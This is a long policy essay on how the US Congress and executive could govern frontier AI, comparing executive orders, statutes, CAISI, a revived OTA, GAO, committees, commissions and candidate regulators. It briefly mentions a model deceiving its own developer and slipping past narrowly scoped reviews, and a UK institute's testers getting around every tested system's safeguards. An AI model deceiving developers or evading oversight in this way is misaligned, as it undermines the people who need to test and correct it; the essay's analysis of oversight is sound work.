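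### How long orders and agencies last

Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of executive orders, but that figure is a poor guide to how long contested orders last, because many old orders deal with routine business that nobody has a reason to revisit. The revocation of Biden's order may therefore be less unusual than the figure suggests. Many of the revoked orders were also simply obsolete. In 1986 Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, most of which had outlived their purpose.

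Political scientist Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) examines how an order's fixed characteristics and the changing politics around it affect how long it lasts. Her data covered revoked orders from 1937 to 2013, and the strength of veto threats helped predict an order's lifespan, according to PoliSciData's *How Do Executive Orders Survive*. Reagan's mass revocation of orders accounts for about 23 percent of the revocations in the data, and her main effects weaken without it. For someone designing an institution, the politics around an order probably matter more than the average time orders last. An order that the other party has promised to repeal, as Republicans did with Biden's in their 2024 platform, can be expected to last only until the next presidential election.

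Agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the count as 251 out of 426, or 59 percent. An older count had found that only 15 percent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973. Agencies were more likely to end when their opponents gained power.

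It is harder to establish whether a founding statute helps an agency last. Lewis (2004) argues in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that agencies Congress has insulated from presidential control tend to outlast others. Insulation usually takes a statute, because a president can remove any protection that an earlier president granted by order. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence that statutes make agencies last. Congress may also give the best protection to agencies that already have wide support, and those might have survived anyway.

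The UK's executive agencies, which ministers can create inside a department without a statute, are a closer match for CAISI. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed these agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close those set up by earlier ministers, especially when an agency was getting a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies before them. If the same holds in Washington, good technical work will not protect a testing centre from a new secretary who wants to be seen making changes.

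### The case for acting by order

The obvious argument for using an executive order is speed. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after the Mythos announcement, and it gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of their tasks, far less than the FRONTIER Act would give developers. Orders are also easier to correct. The NSA can revise its test for a covered model when hacking skills change, but Congress would have to amend a statute to change a number written into it.

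That ease of revision has a drawback, as the fate of the 90-day draft shows. A few advisers and companies needed to persuade only one person, and nobody had to publish the objections or answer them. An agency making a rule would have had to do both.

Orders can also work as trial runs for legislation. Once an office exists, legislators can see what it does and what it costs, and some of the companies it deals with may come to prefer it to the alternatives. *Persistent Unilateral Action* makes a version of this argument with a formal model in which a president's order can help a weak interest group gain strength, softening opposition and making the policy last. Something like this seems to have happened with CAISI. OpenAI, one of the first companies CAISI tested, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to put the research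 computing pilot into statute, and it unanimously approved a bill to do the same for CAISI.

The record suggests using an executive order for work the government itself has to do, and for compulsory reporting only where a statute clearly supports it. A president who wants the reporting to last should start the rulemaking in the first year, partly because the next Congress can quickly repeal a rule finalized in the last months of a term.

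### Putting CAISI into law

By November 2026 CAISI was struggling despite its many supporters. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. CAISI had stopped publishing its test results. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the bills in Congress use the old one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics affect CAISI's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

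The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would establish CAISI in statute within the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the centre would evaluate AI systems, write voluntary security standards and license the independent verification organizations that audit developers. The draft authorizes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and would let CAISI charge fees to those organizations and to large frontier developers. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, which could help it compete for staff with companies such as OpenAI and Google.

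CAISI now gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The draft would raise that to somewhat above the British level, but it would only authorize the spending, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. The separate CAISI bill that the Science Committee approved would authorize less, $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre's work would cost. The committee's chair promised to settle the figure later.

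A statute does not guarantee that an agency can work, either. AmeriCorps, a community service agency, was created by statute, but in 2025 officials from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency put nearly all its staff on leave and ordered an end to almost half its grants. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* describes this as part of an attempt to effectively eliminate several small agencies. Congress can also defund an agency without repealing the law that created it, as it did with its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

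Even so, the statute helped AmeriCorps. States sued, and a federal judge ordered the administration to restore the grants in the states that sued. CAISI has no founding statute for anyone to sue under. The draft bill would supply one, but it lets the commerce secretary appoint the director, so it probably would not have prevented the firing in April. A duty to publish test results by a set date would need its own clause.

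## Giving Congress its own AI experts

CAISI reports to the commerce secretary, so even a well-funded CAISI would leave Congress relying on the executive branch for technical advice. Congress has few experts of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* cites a 2019 review that found that the number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that congressional aides have come to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, with no instructions except that their boss wants to do something on AI. Briefings sponsored by AI companies fill much of this gap in expertise.

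Congress has four main ways to get advice that neither AI companies nor the president controls. It could rebuild the technical office it closed in 1995, set up a special committee, appoint a temporary commission, or use a standing panel of scientists, as the EU and the UN have done. The table compares an example of each, along with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which now does some of the closed office's work.

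| Body | Who sets the agenda | Who appoints | Who pays | Must anyone answer its advice? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Committee chairs, its board or its director | A board of legislators chose the director | Congress, yearly | No | Congress stopped its funding |
| GAO's technology team | Committees and statutes | The president nominates GAO's head; the Senate confirms | Congress, yearly | Agencies must answer recommendations, but not policy options | Congress or GAO's head can shrink or close it |
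| House select committee | Its chair | Party leaders | The House | No | It expires with each Congress unless renewed |
| Commission proposed by Senators Warner and Rounds | The bill creating it | Party leaders pick ten legislators, who pick the rest | Congress | No | Its final report is due within 13 months |
| EU scientific panel | The EU AI Act and its own members | The European Commission | The European Commission | No, but an alert can start an investigation | The EU would have to change the law |

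### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s Congress funded ever larger scientific programmes on the advice of the agencies that would spend the money. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes how Mosher and Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, spent years building support for an office that would work only for Congress. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972.

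A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed OTA. The board chose the director for a term of up to six years, could dismiss the director early, and could issue subpoenas by majority vote. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board, but ordinary members of Congress could not request one on their own.

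For each study, OTA's staff first worked out the question with contractors and an advisory panel deliberately chosen to include experts and interested groups who disagreed. The staff then gathered evidence, held workshops and sent a draft to outside reviewers. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* notes that each assessment offered several policy options. OTA did not recommend one, because its designers thought members wanted a trustworthy account of their choices and would resent being told what to do.

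OTA's budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for most of its last decade, though the 210 people OTA reported in 1993 probably included contractors. Over its lifetime, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. The law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, which would be a serious handicap with frontier AI because much of the evidence comes from testing the models.

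OTA took years to earn trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Some board members had their own aides working inside the office. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, says things improved after the board stopped involving itself in hiring and in choosing advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper sceptical of President Reagan's missile defence plan, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls that year but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said OTA had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

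Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who managed the relevant spending bill in the House, called OTA's staff "good, solid professionals" but argued that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that GAO employed auditors, not scientists. An attempt to keep a smaller OTA inside the Congressional Research Service at $15 million a year failed.

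Packard's case looks weaker in hindsight, because within about six years Congress was paying GAO to try technology assessment. The complaint about speed has held up better. OTA's reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, said they often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA also gave briefings and wrote short memoranda, but its reputation rested on the long reports.

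The Federation of American Scientists, which wants OTA back, says it closed because too few members of Congress used it. This fits the rule on who could request a study. Only the 12 legislators on OTA's board and a few dozen committee chairs could do so, which left most members with little to lose when it closed. The lack of demand also helps explain why OTA closed despite doing good work.

### GAO and the plans to revive OTA

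GAO's first technology assessment, a $500,000 pilot published in 2002, covered biometrics for border security. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a science and technology team. The team had 116 people in 2021, and GAO expected 165 in 2023, more than OTA's permanent staff, although the team also audits federal science programmes. By March 2025 it had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations, according to EPTA's *Science and Technology* (2025), a listing by a network of parliamentary technology offices.

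GAO therefore covers much of what OTA did, and it answers short questions faster. But frontier AI is a small part of its work. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that GAO had finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, and several of those cover its use in medicine or in predicting natural hazards. Requests and mandates from Congress take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, leaving its experts little room to raise problems that no member has asked about.

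GAO's funding is also less secure than its reputation suggests. During the debate over its 2026 budget, staff feared losing about 2,200 jobs and possibly all technology assessment work, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Congress kept the budget flat instead. Even with the increase GAO requested for 2027, its workforce would be about 10 percent smaller than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

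Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the money did not survive negotiations with the Senate. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has introduced revival bills several times since then. His latest, H.R. 10946 of October 2026, has Jay Obernolte as a Republican co-sponsor. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes changes that address several of the old complaints:

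- Individual members could ask for technical help without the board's approval.
- The office would have to reply to those requests within 14 days.
- The board would try to balance formal assessments between the parties, and would publish figures on whose requests the office had completed.
- Scientists and engineers from universities and companies could join for up to a year, under rules on conflicts of interest.

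The 14-day limit should bring in more users, but a small office could spend all its time answering Congress's 535 voting members. The bill provides no money. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent funding request at $6 million, less than a third of OTA's 1995 budget before adjusting for inflation.

### A select or joint committee

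Between September and November 2026, three Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego of Arizona, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, asked for a Senate select committee on AI. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Luján argues that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He wants the committee to hold hearings, bring in technical experts and coordinate the committees that already deal with AI.

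Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of senators and representatives, and made it part of his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as the Senate Democrats' leader (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 (WPXI, *The Latest*). Outside supporters of the idea still include the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) that AI systems that automate AI research pose a danger urgent enough to need such a committee. A House select committee also remains possible.

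Select committees often can investigate and recommend but cannot amend bills and send them to the floor. The House committee on competition with China, created in 2023, works this way. Van Hollen said his joint committee would leave legislative work to the existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Luján's letter did not specify a jurisdiction. If a new committee had no legislative power, a bill like the Great American AI Act draft would still have to pass through as many as eight House committees.

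Giving the new committee that power would mean taking it from existing committees. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV reported. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see which topics the new committee would cover. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the health and labour committee, also did not immediately endorse it. These senators have an obvious interest in keeping their jurisdictions, but their committees also have staff who know the industries that are using AI, which a new committee would lack at first.

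Congress has tried both a stronger committee and a compromise. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, and the law required the government's nuclear agency to keep it fully informed. The committee developed expertise but came to champion the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it. In 2002, the House's standing committees sent their recommendations for the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security to a temporary select committee, which merged them into one bill. The House passed it in July, about five weeks after setting up the select committee. A temporary committee seems the better model for frontier AI because it lets Congress settle the dispute over jurisdiction for one bill without having to settle it permanently.

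Task forces and caucuses, which are more informal groups of members, are easier to create because they don't take bills away from existing committees. The House's bipartisan AI task force published a long report in December 2024. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) lists the report's principles, which included keeping regulation with each sector's existing agencies and moving in small steps. Obernolte chaired the task force and later drafted the Great American AI Act, so it probably helped a few members learn the subject. But its staff and members had no continuing duty to keep track of AI companies.

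Schumer's private forums in 2023 show the risk of informal consultation. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the Senate released no comprehensive record of the forums, so outsiders could not check what company executives had told senators.

### A temporary commission

A commission can bring legislators and outside experts together without a fight over committee jurisdiction. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, proposed one in October 2026 in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. Its members would include committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts, and they would have six months to make a first report. They would consider what the government needs to be able to do, what developers should be responsible for, how information about risks should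 reach regulators, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird also wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for the commission.

Baird's main precedent is the 9/11 Commission, but her account of it shows how long the work can take. A private task force at the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, had spent six months on a plan for sharing intelligence, and the commission took about 20 more months to absorb it into its findings. The commission was also responding to an attack that everyone accepted as the reason for its work, whereas members of Congress still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is.

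The bill from Mark Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, is more detailed, but it is mainly about jobs and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. The Senate majority leader and the House speaker would choose three legislators each, and the two minority leaders two each, so a party that held both chambers would choose six of the ten. Those legislators would add outside experts. The commission would report on employment after seven months and make its final recommendations after 13. If Congress created a frontier AI commission with the same timetable in early 2027, its final advice would come in 2028.

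The closest precedent is the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 with 15 members under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its final report of March 2021 included draft legislative text, and Congress enacted some of its recommendations through the annual defence bills. Many recommendations were for the president or agencies, and Congress enacted others only in part, so a single percentage for its success would be misleading. The draft text and a bill that passes every year probably helped as much as the quality of the advice. The commission did worse on openness, and a federal court ruled in 2020 that it had to follow the law on open meetings. Schmidt's investments in technology companies also drew criticism, and any commission that included AI developers would face the same problem.

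### Standing scientific panels

The EU AI Act gives outside scientists a formal way to prompt a regulator to act. A scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models, if the panel suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The Commission can also request information from a developer on the panel's behalf.

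The European Commission's rules allow the panel up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. But the Commission selects them and can decline to act on an alert. It could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, so by December alerts had been able to lead to enforcement for only four months, which is too short a time to judge the panel by its results.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel is meant to summarize the evidence in an annual report without prescribing policy, and the first report was due at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel cannot require companies to give it information, and no government has to reply to it. It could give Congress a shared account of the science, but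 an annual report is too slow for decisions about a particular model.

The alert is the most useful part of the European design for Congress to borrow. A statute could let scientists in a revived OTA send alerts to both the regulator and the relevant committees, and require the regulator to reply publicly by a set date. That would give advisers some influence without giving them power over companies. None of the American proposals described here is known to include such alerts.

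### Six weeks to assess a new model

Suppose a developer announces a model that it says is much better at hacking, and a committee has six weeks to find out whether the model raises the risk of serious cyberattacks.

GAO could help on the first day. It says that its experts can answer a question in as little as 24 hours, but that its two-page explainers take three months. Full assessments are meant to take no more than a year, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. GAO is already studying how AI has affected attackers' abilities, and EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* lists the study as starting in May 2026. If it takes a year, it will be useful background in spring 2027 but may contain little about the newest model. The office in Takano's bill could answer by the end of the second week, leaving four weeks for follow-up questions.

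These experts would mostly review tests run by others. OTA's law entitles it to information from federal agencies, so a revived office could ask for any results that CAISI or the National Security Agency had. It would need a subpoena from its board to make the developer hand over its own results. A select committee with subpoena power could try to get those results directly and question the testers in a closed session, if it already existed and had staff who could understand the answers.

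A commission would help only if it was already running. The Warner-Rounds bill allows 45 days just to choose the members, three days more than the committee has. The EU panel could send an alert in time, but the alert would go to Brussels. The UN panel could offer only its latest annual report.

Six weeks is enough for a serious assessment if the assessors have access to the company. METR and Redwood Research published theirs 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI gave them access voluntarily. The best arrangement for Congress is probably a small permanent office that works with a committee able to compel evidence. If Congress wants that office to test models itself, it will have to lift the old ban on test facilities and provide much more than $6 million.

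## Choosing which body regulates

A technical office in Congress could discover that a developer's safeguards were weak but could not make the company fix them. That takes a regulator, and members of Congress disagree about which body should regulate. Their bills and outlines since September 2025 name three existing departments, the NSA and two bodies that do not yet exist.

| Body | Proposal | How it would control developers |
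|---|---|---|
| An under secretary in Commerce; in Trahan's November revision, an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary | FRONTIER Act | Rules and outside verifiers; the commerce secretary could suspend a model |
| The commerce secretary | Talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Demands for proof of reasonable precautions; government auditors |
| A permanent board in Commerce | Warner, Schatz and Kim | In Warner's earlier July bill, the NSA would get each model 21 days before release |
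| NIST, the standards institute in Commerce | Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Safety standards, continuous testing, audits before release |
| The NSA, under rules from Commerce | American AI Security Act | A 30-day review before release, which could run 30 days longer |
| The Energy Department | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Compulsory testing before release |
| The Homeland Security Department | AI Kill Switch Act | Rules on shutdown controls; orders to slow or stop a system |
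| A new agency | Khanna | Licences to train and deploy models |
| A new Department of AI | Sanders and Casar | Company charters; approval before release |

Most of these plans rely on Commerce, which already houses CAISI. The idea goes back at least to 2024, when five senators from both parties proposed an AI Safety Review Office there (Office of Senator Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Other agencies also have relevant expertise. The NSA employs some of the government's best hackers, and Energy runs laboratories with long experience of secret work on nuclear weapons. That experience may be why Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy for the testing programme described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

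Putting a regulator alongside the experts it needs saves time on hiring but tends to narrow what the regulator checks for. According to MeriTalk, the NSA's reviews under the American AI Security Act would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model that deceived its own developer might therefore pass these reviews.

### Existing agencies and the FTC's investigation

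The quickest option is to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one. In September 2026 Trump said existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy, offers a current test of that view. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and also marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

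The marketing materials matter because the FTC's main statute bans unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers its safeguards worked when it knew they didn't, the FTC could call the claim deceptive without any AI law. Unfairness is harder to show. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A small chance of an enormous disaster does not fit that definition well. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It typically negotiates an order about future conduct and seeks fines if the company breaks the order.

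The FTC can get information now, but it has little authority to stop a release and few people who understand frontier models. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House AI task force that seemed to Engadget more concerned with keeping American industry ahead than with regulation. The FTC is probably most useful as a backstop that holds companies to their public promises. A law that made developers publish safety frameworks would give it more promises to enforce.

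Other agencies already regulate particular uses of AI, such as in medical devices and cars. They know how things go wrong in their fields, and a frontier regulator would be a poor substitute for them. But none of them is responsible for a model before anyone has put it to use.

There is also a case for letting several agencies act against the same danger, since one of them may be slow or under political pressure. The FRONTIER Act would instead make the commerce secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Representative Trahan's office. Companies would know whom they were dealing with, unlike in June, when the government used export controls to stop two Anthropic models. But if the secretary refused to act, nobody else could act on those grounds.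 One lead regulator with a duty to consult the NSA and others seems workable, as long as another official can at least force the secretary to give a written answer.

### An office or a board in Commerce

The FRONTIER Act as introduced creates its regulator in a single line of the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the new under secretary's duties. The office would write rules for safety frameworks and outside verifiers, license the verifiers, review incident reports and hold unredacted company documents. The bill authorizes no money for this work and no special pay for experts, both of which the June draft had offered CAISI. The commerce secretary alone would choose the under secretary, although the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department.

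Trahan's November revision would fix the appointment problem by replacing the under secretary with an Office of AI Security, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could then ask about the nominee's technical knowledge and ties to industry. But confirmation can leave a post empty for months, so the final text should let an acting head begin writing the rules. The office will still need money and staff.

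The proposal under discussion in Senate talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would rely on the secretary more directly. Reuters reported that the secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" would mean or how involved courts would be in blocking a release.

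A board would spread the responsibility. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want a permanent AI safety board in Commerce, according to IBTimes UK. Warner's July bill had put a similar board in NIST and set fines of at least $100,000 a day for developers that withheld their models from the NSA, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the law professor Cass Sunstein argues for a board of about five members because it would deliberate more and bring more perspectives to the top. It could also keep working when one member left. But boards can deadlock or have too few members to vote, so the power to act in an emergency probably belongs with one person.

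### A new agency

Sunstein would put that board at the head of a new agency with powers to investigate, demand reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether the agency should also license developers. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was more definite in a September statement, calling for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" and for certification before release (Khanna, 2026).

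Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would have the agency license training and deployment, and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. It would also set standards for test environments and kill switches, and regulate advanced chips, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Khanna drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, go further. Their bill would require companies to get a federal charter and open their systems, staff and facilities to a Department of AI, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

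A new agency would work only on frontier AI, while an office in the Commerce Department would have to compete for attention with trade policy and weather forecasting. But a new agency would take longer to set up. President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, even though it could take staff and powers from existing agencies. An AI agency would have fewer existing staff to draw on.

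Politicization is another worry. Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* objects that a cabinet-level agency would decide which AI systems could proceed. The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to an office under the commerce secretary, who is also in the cabinet. It is also unclear how far Congress could protect either body from the president, because the Supreme Court has sharply limited independent agencies.

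### Promotion and safety in one body

The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business grow and export. Nuclear power offers the closest warning about giving such a body a safety job. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the AEC's own experts, were accusing it of playing down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another agency.

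The split alone did not produce a strong regulator. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Later, critics made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was too restrictive. No reactor whose builder first applied to the NRC entered service until 2023, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

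The nuclear case shows that separating regulation from promotion removes one conflict of interest, but a regulator's staff, habits and instructions still determine how it behaves. An AI regulator inside Commerce would need at least its own budget line and a mandate limited to safety. The comparison is limited, because the AEC regulated a technology that the government had invented, and reactors took years to build and stayed in place. An AI company can copy a model in minutes and change it every few weeks, so its regulator would have to work faster than the NRC.

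### Permission or supervision

Under pre-approval, a company must wait for a regulator's consent before it trains or releases a model. Under supervision, the company can go ahead, but officials examine it continuously and can order changes, as bank examiners do. The choice affects how many people the regulator needs and who suffers when the regulator is slow.

Drug regulation shows why it matters what happens when a regulator misses its deadline. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, at first 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide and kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress changed the law in 1962 to require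 FDA approval before a drug could be sold, based on evidence that it was both safe and effective.

The American AI Security Act resembles the system before 1962. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. If the government had too few reviewers, many models would be released by default. Removing the default would let an understaffed agency delay a harmless model indefinitely. A fair compromise might be to let the reviewer pause the deadline, but only if it publishes its reasons.

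Deadlines can distort reviews, too. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, and the corrected effect was smaller.

Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) explains why the drug-approval model fits frontier AI poorly. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, so a trial can test it for that use. A frontier AI model is hard even to define as a product, because other companies modify it and build on it, and nobody can assign reliable odds to the worst harms. The FDA also oversees tests on people before a drug goes on sale, whereas approval at release would not cover an AI company's internal tests. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect better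 testing methods to make it more practical.

Aviation shows the risk of letting companies carry out a regulator's checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight.

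Delegation had a good record before that, and American airlines went from 2009 to early 2025 without a major fatal crash. The lesson is only that an agency that delegates must keep enough engineers to notice what the company has left out. The FRONTIER Act would delegate much of its checking to outside verifiers, so an office without funds or hiring powers looks risky. Aircraft inspectors also work from agreed engineering standards and decades of accident records, and an AI regulator would start with few of either.

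Critics of pre-approval also point to aviation. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. It quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who fears that companies would only meet the official standard instead of "competing on safety". Companies could do the same under supervision, but supervisors can ask for more when they find a weakness, without waiting for a new application.

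### Can a regulator know enough?

The best-known case for a dedicated regime is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear in frontier models without warning, that a released model is hard to make reliably safe against misuse, and that its abilities can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. They conclude that rules about particular uses would come too late and that government has to be involved while companies are still developing the model. They propose safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to give officials information, and an authority that can enforce the standards, perhaps by licensing.

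Neel Guha and colleagues respond to this kind of proposal in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that rules often miss their targets. A rule may not reduce the harm that motivated it, for example because nobody can measure what it requires, or it may serve one goal at the expense of another, as when licensing protects large companies from smaller rivals. They also ask who in government has the expertise to apply the rules, and how an agency would keep its remit from expanding to cover nearly all software. They add that some harms people blame on AI need changes to other laws.

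Jeremy Howard, a researcher who promotes open access to AI, replied more sharply to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licensing would create a new danger by concentrating power in the companies and governments allowed to use the strongest models. Anderljung and some of his co-authors later moved towards flexibility. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommended starting with broad principles under close supervision and writing specific rules as good practice became clearer.

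The Hugging Face break-in strengthens the argument for watching models during development. It supports licensing much less, because nobody has shown that an official reviewer would have predicted the break-in. Guha and colleagues' question about expertise also remains open in Washington. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than developers to understand the technology, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. He is right about Congress, but that doesn't mean no public body can hire people who understand the technology.

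### Bodies already at work in Brussels and London

The UK AI Security Institute is good evidence that a government body can attract the expertise needed to test frontier AI. The British government started it in 2023 as a taskforce within its technology department and gave it about £66 million a year. It recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly by paying far more than most of the civil service does. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had tested more than 30 models since 2023 and had found ways around the safeguards of every system its testers tried to break. Companies have used such findings to repair their models before release.

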